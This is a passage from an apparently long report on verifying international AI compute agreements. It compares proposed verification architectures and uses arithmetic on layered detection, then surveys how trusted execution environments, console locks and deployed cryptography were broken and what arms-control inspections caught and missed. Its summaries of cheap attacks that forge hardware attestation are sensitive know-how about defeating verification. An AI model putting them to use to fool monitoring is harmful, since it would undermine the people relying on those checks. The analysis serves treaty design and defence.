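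The prover could also split a violation between declared and hidden sites so that each part is too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

### A smaller combination

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also starts from the view that every verification tool is imperfect and that states will often have to combine them. One of its schemes needs only two new pieces of infrastructure: simple, verification-only hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

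*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a combined system in which hardware would produce commitments, as the taps do in Cankaya's design, and a neutral data centre would check them, as his sealed room does. The main difference is that both sides would oversee the neutral data centre, while the sealed room sits inside the prover's data centre and each side relies on its own processors.

The neutral data centre can also protect the verifier's secrets. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a prover that saw the questions could train the model to pass.

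Harack and colleagues designed their proposals to work under four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover that secret work.

Even so, they judge that rules on data-centre computing, which cannot be verified today, would become verifiable after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify. Agreements to pool resources for a shared project can already be verified, so which tools are worth funding depends partly on which agreement states are likely to want.

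Harack would start with confidential computing, which is already on sale. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used it in a demonstration where the parties inspected the code together, then ran it on data that each kept private. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined United States or China. He would therefore use a weaker method while researchers develop a stronger one.

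### Many designs or one

Amodo wants many more teams to produce their own reference architectures, which are complete designs that others can criticise and build. Each would aim to verify a specific claim, such as that a cluster runs only inference. The firm's goal is "radical optionality" instead of a single plan. Some tools can check several rules and others only one, and Amodo says it needs governments and companies to tell it which claims matter most. Until they do, a single design might verify the wrong claim.

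Cankaya argues that planning under tight timelines requires "some strategic bets, instead of hedging too much and keeping all options open". He thinks the field is held back by a lack of shared vision and skilled people, and that clear goals would make it easier to hire and raise money. A specific design also gives critics something definite to attack, first on paper and then in the laboratory. He would therefore give low priority to the mutually trusted processors that FlexHEG depends on, and treat zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback.

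His own design has several layers, including the guards, the clusters that check each other, and taps that are each built from separate devices with different suppliers. An attacker would have to defeat all of these at every attempt. He therefore agrees with Baker and colleagues that a finished system needs redundancy, but they differ over how many separate systems researchers should develop before states choose one.

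Some simple arithmetic shows when splitting the money makes sense. Suppose one well-funded project has a 40% chance of being ready when governments ask for it. A funder could instead give a third of the money to each of three projects. If each had a 20% chance and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would be ready is

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 49%

If the smaller budgets cut each project's chance to 10%, the result is only 27%. The break-even point is about 16%.

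Splitting the money therefore works well for projects that a small team can finish. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed is one such project, so a funder could pay for a demonstration of it and for several rival designs. A guarantee processor is a much larger project and could easily go unfinished if it received only a third of its budget. Amodo's advice suits the design stage, and Cankaya's argument grows stronger as projects become more expensive.

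### When layers fail together

Redundancy is most valuable when methods fail for different reasons. If two methods each miss 20% of violations and their failures are independent, 4% of violations (0.2 × 0.2) escape both.

Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats both. This shared cause operates in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each layer misses one violation in nine, which brings its total back to 20%. The chance that both miss is then

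0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

The second layer now reduces the misses from 20% to 11%, instead of to 4%. Adding more layers of the same kind barely helps:

| Number of layers | Violations missed if failures are independent | Violations missed with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 10.0% |

If the verifier instead kept two layers and made the shared cause half as common, the two layers together would miss about 6%. Removing a shared weakness can lower the miss rate more than adding four layers.

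These percentages are illustrative, since researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. They also overstate the verifier's chances, because they treat the shared cause as a matter of luck, when a prover would look for it. Cankaya points out that a state could secretly test attacks on a copy of the verification equipment and use only those that worked reliably. It could not rehearse in the same way against an employee who might talk, so there is good reason to combine technical methods with ones that rely on people.

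One likely shared cause of failure is a common chip supplier. If the same factory made the AI chips and the devices that monitor them, someone who sabotaged the factory could compromise both. Recomputation could also be vulnerable. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier may want to rerun work on the same type of chip that the prover used, and a hidden flaw in that chip could distort the rerun. The verifier could imitate the chip on processors it trusts, but one expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, which is practical only for very small amounts of work. Cankaya's results on sampled inference suggest that checking that little may be enough.

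Taps, power sensors and chip counts also depend on inspectors or guards who control what enters the building, so a prover who bribed or deceived the guards might defeat several methods at once. Many schemes need a computing facility that both sides trust with secret data. Baker and colleagues need one to analyse the readings from taps and sensors, Harack and colleagues rely on a neutral data centre, and Scher and Thiergart would use a mutually trusted data centre to rerun samples of training. If states cannot agree on such a facility, all these plans could fail.

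An undeclared data centre would evade proofs, taps and power sensors. In an online exchange headed *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya called hidden data centres "a very important, upstream problem" and thought the solutions were more political than technological. Chips that stop working without a licence could disable a hidden cluster, but Baker and colleagues consider this method only partly independent of the others. The verifier would first have to trace the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, probably with satellite images and informants.

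The layers that rely on people also share a weakness. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spying all at once, though intelligence services might still intercept its messages.

More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six layers wrongly flagged an honest prover once in a hundred years, on average, the prover would face about a 6% chance of a false accusation every year. The verifier could wait until two layers agreed before making an accusation. But with only two layers, each independently catching 80% of violations, that rule would catch only 64%.

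### Methods that help or hinder each other

Some combinations of methods do much more than add a second chance of detection. Guards make taps hard to bypass, taps give inspectors evidence they could not collect by looking at the machines, and reruns fill the gaps that power sensors leave.

Employees can reduce the risk from a shared supplier. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said many people at a chip maker would normally know about a change to an existing design, because the change needs several approvals and the company tests its chips for anomalies. A saboteur would have to hide the change from these people or keep them quiet.

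Other methods interfere with each other. Taps on the links between chips are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the verifier's equipment has the key. Guarantee processors would encrypt that traffic to control which chips can work together, and developers may also want to encrypt it to protect their models. Teams that design taps and guarantee processors separately could produce incompatible equipment unless they settle early who will hold the keys. Each extra device in the data centre also gives the verifier another possible way to steal secrets.

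Proofs, taps and guarantee processors compete for some of the same engineers, because all three need people who understand how AI chips round numbers and exchange data. Inspections and whistleblower programmes mostly need negotiators, lawyers and investigators, so funding them takes few engineers away from the technical work. However, Baker and colleagues' selected list of research problems includes none for the three layers that rely on people, partly because the team's research was unclassified, so a funder who followed the list would pay only for technology.

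### What comes first

Baker and colleagues want research funding, pilot projects and adversarial testing across the technical layers. They suggest states could rely at first on methods closer to ready and leave secure AI chips for later. Harack would begin with the confidential computing that companies already sell. Amodo would begin with many competing designs, and Cankaya with taps and a sealed room.

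They disagree partly because they worry about different failures. Baker and colleagues think a state will find a way around any single method. Amodo fears that governments will ask for verification of a claim nobody has prepared to check, while Cankaya fears that the field will have several half-finished systems when an agreement needs one that works.

Several methods can fail for the same reason, so a funder has reason to start with whatever those methods have in common. A small computing facility that two hostile parties can both secure is a good candidate, since taps, sensors and the neutral data centre all need something like it. Finding hidden chips is just as important to the whole portfolio, but it has fewer obvious sponsors. The teams designing taps and proofs leave it to others, and much of the work depends on company records, customs data and access to factories, which research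 grants alone cannot provide.

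## How secure hardware and deployed cryptography have held up

Most of the technical proposals depend on secure chips or cryptographic software that can resist a state that wants to cheat. Nobody has tested either under a treaty, but companies have relied on both for decades, while researchers, hobbyists and intelligence services have tried to break them. Hardware in an attacker's possession has usually failed, sometimes within months. The mathematics behind cryptography has rarely failed, but the software and standards built on it often have.

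### Protected servers

Cloud companies sell trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a way to keep a customer's data private even from the cloud company itself. Between September 2025 and September 2026, academics broke the TEEs on Intel and AMD server processors again and again. Six of the attacks show the range:

| Attack | Published | Found by | Reported cost | Physical access | Vendor's reply |
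|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Under €50 | Brief | Outside the threat model |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Outside the threat model |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | CISPA | Software only | None | Firmware fixes |
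| Fabricked | April 2026 | ETH Zurich | Software only | None | Fixes issued |
| DDRop | September 2026 | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham, Google | $159 in parts | Minutes, once | Outside the threat model |

Battering RAM bypassed the fixes Intel and AMD made after an earlier attack by the same team. KU Leuven warned that an attacker could use it without leaving a trace. The timings for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The post also describes a forged TEE.fail attestation that contained nonsense but still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

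The attacks proved far cheaper than experts had assumed. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the price of the equipment needed at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

Their result also undermined attestation for AI chips, because Nvidia's system depends partly on the processor next to the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote customer checks a report from the AI chip together with one from the Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report and present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads with no TEE protection. They did not break the AI chip itself, but a treaty verifier relying on the same check would have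 been misled about which software was running.

A customer who rents several linked chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line cannot yet use attestation to check the software that routes data between them, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). A verifier would want to check that software because the routing determines which chips work together as a cluster.

Intel did not regard the 2025 attacks as flaws to fix, pointing out that it had said in 2021 that its memory encryption gave only limited protection against attackers with physical access. It also told Chuang and colleagues that a firmware update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise ruled out any mitigation for TEE.fail. The weakness had been public for four years, but the 2025 attacks showed how little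 it cost to exploit.

Some of the 2026 attacks did not need physical access. StackWarp affected every generation of AMD's Zen processors from the first, in 2017, through Zen 5. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD had released most of its fixes before the researchers published. Fabricked let a malicious cloud company read protected memory and forge attestations, and Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time.

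DDRop is the attack that matters most for treaties. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that after one short visit to a server, an attacker could do everything else through software. On Intel servers, the researchers forged the evidence that a protected program had started in a known, trusted state. Intel had suggested a stronger memory-protection mode as an extra defence against Battering RAM, but DDRop can forge this evidence even with that mode on. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's processors was more limited and that no simple software patch is possible.

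### Why vendors leave out physical attacks

A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a product should withstand. Confidential computing has always left physical attacks off that list, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) observes. The reason is partly commercial, since cloud customers worry mainly about hackers, other customers on the same machine and administrators working remotely, and they rely on the cloud company's guards and locks to prevent physical attacks.

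The other reason is an engineering trade-off between encryption strength and memory capacity. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up some of that strength to protect up to a terabyte on servers. AI models also need a lot of memory, so designers of verification hardware for them will face the same trade-off.

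Researchers who adapt TEEs to AI often accept the vendors' assumptions. *PAL*M* (2026) uses Intel and Nvidia hardware to attest to properties of AI models, but it does not cover attacks on memory connections or the physical swapping of chips. AMD excludes physical attacks and, in its *TDXRay*, also placed a set of software techniques for spying on protected programs outside its threat model because it had already documented them.

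Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, was unimpressed by the vendors' defence that the 2025 attacks need physical access, since TEEs are supposed to protect against whoever runs the machine. For many businesses, though, that defence is workable. Intel advises customers to consider who physically protects a server, and some customers now accept only machines they know are in secure buildings. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control.

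A treaty verifier cannot use this answer, because the suspected party owns the building, pays the guards and can take as long as it likes. A May workshop of more than 100 researchers reached a similar view. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that attestations produced inside an adversary's data centre are probably insufficient on their own against a state, and that measurements taken from outside are likely to be more robust.

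### Locked chips and games consoles

Server TEEs were never designed to resist attacks by the server's owner, so their record may make secure hardware look weaker than it is. Makers of games consoles and graphics cards have tried to build hardware that resists its owners, with mixed results.

In February 2021, Nvidia began selling a graphics card that ran at about half speed when it mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company wanted miners to leave the cards for gamers, and said the limit relied on a secure link between the chip, its firmware and the driver software. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash offered free software that it said restored full speed on most of the restricted cards. Nvidia dropped the limiter later that year, after Ethereum stopped using miners.

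The mining limiter is the closest commercial precedent for a chip that slows down without a licence. It had to detect mining from the pattern of calculations, which miners could disguise. That is harder than a licence check, which only has to verify a signature. Still, once NiceHash had a working bypass, every owner could download it.

Consoles are a better test of signature checks, because they refuse to run software that the maker hasn't signed. The Nintendo Switch's checks lasted about 13 months, until researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of its Nvidia chip in April 2018. Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had already sold, so it changed the hardware in later ones. The checks on Sony's PlayStation 3 lasted about four years, until hackers obtained a key for signing software. They could do this because Sony had misused a sound signature method, and Sony sued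 some of them.

Microsoft's Xbox One, on sale from November 2013, held out for more than 12 years. Its designers treated the owner as an attacker from the start, and the security engineer Tony Chen described their defences publicly in 2019 (Pure Xbox, 2026). In March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls the first compromise of the console's start-up code. According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the method works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use, but Microsoft cannot patch it.

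The Xbox One shows that a company can make cheap hardware much harder to break when it includes physical attacks in the threat model. That is encouraging for devices such as the guarantee processor, whose designers could do the same. But hackers also had less reason to attack the Xbox One, because Microsoft let owners run their own software in a special mode and many of the console's games were available on ordinary computers. No intelligence service had an obvious reason to attack it, and one that succeeded would not have disclosed it.

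### Sound mathematics, faulty software

The hash functions and signatures that verification depends on have a good record, and there has usually been warning when one has weakened. In 2005, researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a hash function standardised in 1995. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first practical attack in 2017, so users had 12 years to switch. Switching can be difficult with chips because, as Ansari notes, replacing a method built into hardware means replacing the hardware.

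Cryptography based on newer mathematics is riskier. SIKE, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had spent almost five years in a public competition when two researchers broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. Proof systems also use some recent mathematics, although most of their known failures have had other causes.

The most alarming flaw was in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. Zcash launched in October 2016 with a proof system from a paper first published in 2013. In March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found a flaw that would have let anyone who knew about it create counterfeit coins without special equipment. Expert reviewers and auditors had missed it. The paper had no complete security proof of its own and relied largely on the proof system's similarity to an earlier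 one.

The company told only a handful of people, replaced the proof system in October 2018 and announced the flaw the following February. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Nobody could check individual payments because the proofs hid them. But the public could see how many coins entered and left the hidden pool, and those totals looked normal.

A verifier of AI agreements would have the same difficulty, because a forged proof passes the same check as a genuine one, and the secrecy that makes proofs attractive also hides the forgery. The verifier would want an independent total to compare against, as Zcash had, and power readings could provide one.

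In January 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*, an attack on the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces a live verifier's challenges with hashes. Cryptographers have used the method since the 1980s and knew it could fail in artificial examples, but many expected it to be safe in practical systems. In one popular kind of proof system, the attack lets a prover who chooses the program obtain a valid proof of a false result, whichever hash function the system uses. The prover can also rewrite any program so that it still computes the same thing but allows a false proof.

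Testing that a program gives the right answers therefore isn't enough to show that proofs about it can be trusted. This is a reason for both sides in the training blueprint of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues to agree on the exact code of the public checker, not just on what it does. Treaty parties could also avoid the problem by having the verifier send its own random challenges, but the proof would then convince only that verifier, because other states could not be sure the challenges were random.

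Ordinary programming mistakes are more common than either of these. A 2024 survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, *What Don't We Know?*, collected 141 vulnerabilities in real proof software. Most of the vulnerabilities in the equations that describe the computation were missing equations, which let a false result pass. Tests with honest computations rarely reveal this mistake, because an honest computation satisfies the missing equation anyway. In 2023, Dao and colleagues found 36 programs, covering 12 proof systems, that applied the Fiat–Shamir method incorrectly.

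Attestation protocols for TEEs have failed too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, showing that a customer can check that a server is genuine and then unknowingly send data to a different, compromised machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included one that Meta uses for WhatsApp. A treaty verifier would face the same uncertainty about which machine it was connected to.

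### Weak by design

Some cryptography has failed because a government wanted it to. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could hold a secret that let them predict its output. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after *The New York Times* had reported on the NSA's role using documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly adding a back door.

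Someone other than the NSA may also have benefited from Dual_EC. In December 2015, the network-equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers then discovered that someone had changed the Dual_EC constant in Juniper's software in 2012, which would have let the intruder read encrypted traffic. The change went unnoticed for about three years.

The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970 for about $5.75 million and sold weakened cipher machines to more than 120 governments, though never to the Soviet Union or China. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story in 2020, drawing on the agencies' own histories. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known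 since 1993.

Outsiders had suspected both Dual_EC and Crypto AG for years, but only leaked or internal documents confirmed their suspicions. Published research is therefore a poor guide to what states can do, and the price of an academic attack is an upper limit on what a state would have to pay. If a university team can forge an Intel attestation with $159 of parts, a state can do it for the same amount or less, and it may have methods that no university has found.

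The Ritual engineer thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for their processors and that a government could use legal powers to demand them, though he calls this speculative. He points out that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and usually forbid the recipient to disclose the demand.

### One success or a thousand

Console hackers and academics can work in their own laboratories, ruin several machines and publish as soon as they defeat the security of one. A state that secretly breaks a treaty may have to tamper with hundreds of machines in buildings that inspectors visit, and hide the evidence for years.

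Suppose a forbidden project needs 1,000 servers, and tampering with each carries a 0.5% chance that an inspector will notice. The chance that nobody notices any of it is

0.995^1,000 ≈ 0.7%

With 100 servers, the chance is 61%.

Cost is much less of an obstacle. The published attacks are far cheaper than the chip-by-chip circuit editing that Ansari thought even a state could not afford on a large scale. At 15 minutes per server, ten technicians could treat 1,000 servers in about 25 hours each. Fitting every server with a $159 device would cost $159,000, while the 8,000 AI chips inside would cost about $240 million at $30,000 each. A real operation would be slower than a laboratory demonstration, but neither time nor money would stop a state. All the protection comes from the 0.5%, meaning seals, cameras and inspectors. If nobody checks the machines, a state can repeat the attack as often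 as it likes.

A state, too, sometimes needs only one success. The key that Chuang and colleagues extracted could sign false reports on behalf of any machine, so a state that stole one such key would run the 0.5% risk once instead of 1,000 times. A verifier can make the state repeat the attack on each server by recording which key belongs to which declared server and rejecting any key that appears elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain companies introducing a similar list of approved processors. Such a list would not help against a flaw that works through software on every machine, as Fabricked did, or against a defect in a proof system.

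Running the same computation on machines with different owners also helps, because, as the Ritual engineer notes, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But every extra operator is another place from which the data can leak. The three clusters in Cankaya's sealed room provide this check against false results, and he surrounds them with so many barriers because of the risk of leaks.

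The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence, as of October 2025, that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful covert attack would leave little evidence.

### AI bug finding and formal verification

AI systems are getting better at finding security flaws. The AViD workshop's report quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Both sides of a treaty could use such tools. The verifier could search a published design before anyone installs it, while the prover could keep searching the installed equipment and keep its findings secret.

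The advantage probably depends on how quickly the equipment can be repaired. After researchers at ETH Zurich found two further flaws in AMD's protected servers, called Mior and Skyfall, AMD dated its first fixes 12 August 2026 but planned to release firmware to server makers in November and December, according to The Hacker News (2026). Under a treaty, repairs could take longer, because each side would want to inspect the other's updates for back doors. Flaws in a chip's permanent circuits would last as long as the chip. Faster bug finding therefore favours equipment whose software the parties can replace, and makes it riskier to build functions permanently into silicon.

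Formal verification could do more for the defence. Engineers specify exactly what a program or circuit must do and produce a computer-checked mathematical proof that it does so. This should catch missing equations in proof software, and an attempt to write a complete proof for Zcash's original system would probably have exposed the gap. The standards group working on attestation is adding formal verification for similar reasons. At the AViD workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT argued that cheaper formal verification could help eliminate flaws in hardware and software.

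Formal verification proves only that a system meets its specification. It would not have stopped Battering RAM, because Intel's memory encryption worked as specified and the specification did not cover an attacker who adds a circuit board to the machine. It also would not have protected Crypto AG's customers, whose supplier wanted the machines to be weak.

Full verification is most practical for small components. Nobody can fully verify a modern server processor, but the gateway's firmware, the software of a guarantee processor and the public checker in the training blueprint are small enough to attempt. A funder could pay one team to verify each of them and another to attack the finished device with unlimited physical access, which the commercial products were never designed to withstand.

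## What inspectors, informants and intelligence have caught and missed

States have relied on inspectors, informants and intelligence services for much longer than on secure chips, often against governments determined to deceive them. The known cases include only violations that somebody eventually found, so they probably make detection look easier than it is.

### Iraq before 1991

In 1969, Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared, mostly reactor fuel at a research centre called Tuwaitha, and found it in place. From about 1982, Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Some of this work went on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit.

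Intelligence services also missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme. American planners began the 1991 Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. David Kay, who led some of those inspections, described how Iraq disguised an enrichment plant at Tarmiya by powering it through buried cables from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away.

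After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In mid-1991 a defector told American officials about the enrichment equipment, and inspectors tracked it to a military site near Fallujah. They photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

Iraq hid its biological weapons for four more years. Inspectors obtained suppliers' records and found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed a tiny fraction of that, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted to that too in August, after Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The missing growth media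 are probably the closest precedent for counting AI chips, because inspectors inferred a secret programme from purchases that the declared activities could not explain.

### North Korea's plutonium

Chemists can estimate when a state separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Fresh plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount built up since then gives the date. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, and about 14% after three.

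In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples from the reprocessing plant's equipment and waste, and the samples' ages pointed to several separations over about three years. American satellite images also showed what looked like two hidden waste stores.

The IAEA demanded to see the stores in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. Inspectors had caught the false declaration within months, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon 14 years later, in October 2006.

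### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme, largely through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some leading American scientists found this plausible until a team visited the city in 1992 and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

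Better evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, and Kanatjan Alibekov, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme that year.

This case should worry anyone who expects insiders to expose a secret AI project. Some estimates put Biopreparat's workforce at 30,000 or more, and it had existed for about 15 years when Pasechnik left. At a rate of one major defector per 450,000 person-years, a project with 300 people would have less than a 0.1% chance of producing one in any year. The comparison is crude, because most employees knew only their own part of the work, few could travel, and intelligence services may have had sources they never revealed. Still, a 1% chance that each person reports a violation looks optimistic for a closed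 state.

### Iran from Natanz to the lost inspectors

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Foreign intelligence services had probably noticed Natanz already and may have given the group its information. Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach, because the rules that applied to Iran required it to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

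Inspectors found evidence of enrichment work that Iran should have declared. Iran kept them from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran and renovated the building in the meantime. When inspectors swabbed it in August 2003, they still found particles of enriched uranium.

Intelligence services found the next plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, apparently after learning that foreign governments knew. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran had been hiding it for years.

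Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and let inspectors monitor its supply chain, including its centrifuge workshops. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Inspectors lost access to the workshops in February 2021.

Inspectors now have much less access in Iran. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November, but Iran then ended the arrangement governing their visits, according to a statement by the agency's head to the board (IAEA 2025).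 More American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* and the agency's own reports.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on the day the first strikes began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. If enriched further, it would be enough for 10 weapons by the agency's standard, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency can no longer account for any of it. Commercial satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of the material, but not what the vehicles carry. The IAEA also does not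 know the exact location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants.

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. It had put off that step three times, according to ABP Live's opinion piece *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), although inspectors had been investigating the undeclared sites since 2018. The council is unlikely to act, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any response.

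Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says the bombing has made safe access "materially impossible". On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

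### Syria's incomplete declaration

In September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, removed and destroyed them.

Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in Syria's chemical weapons declaration, and reported 26 unresolved issues from 2014 onwards. The OPCW's investigators concluded that government forces had gone on using sarin and chlorine. But inspectors could not show what was missing while Bashar al-Assad's government controlled the sites.

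After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government opened Syria to inspectors. In May 2026, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). This proved that Syria's 2013 declaration was incomplete. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more. In June, the new government added a production facility and two storage facilities to the declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

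In August, inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs in Syria. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* counts 19 of the 26 issues as still open. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia, Assad's former ally, still disputes the findings against his government.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended. After that, each relied on its own satellites and other intelligence.

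Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had hidden the violation. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a banned missile. An AI developer could try something similar by dividing a forbidden training run into permitted pieces.

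The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014, but it did not reveal the missile's name until late 2017, so Russian officials could claim not to know which missile the Americans meant. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's launch canister and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States dismissed the display because looking at a canister doesn't show how far the missile can fly. It left the treaty that August, with Russia still denying any violation.

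### The false alarm over Iraq

American intelligence agencies missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. In October 2002, they wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding it and had chemical and biological weapons. An important source, codenamed Curveball, was an Iraqi in Germany who described mobile biological laboratories. The CIA did not question him before the war, and he admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

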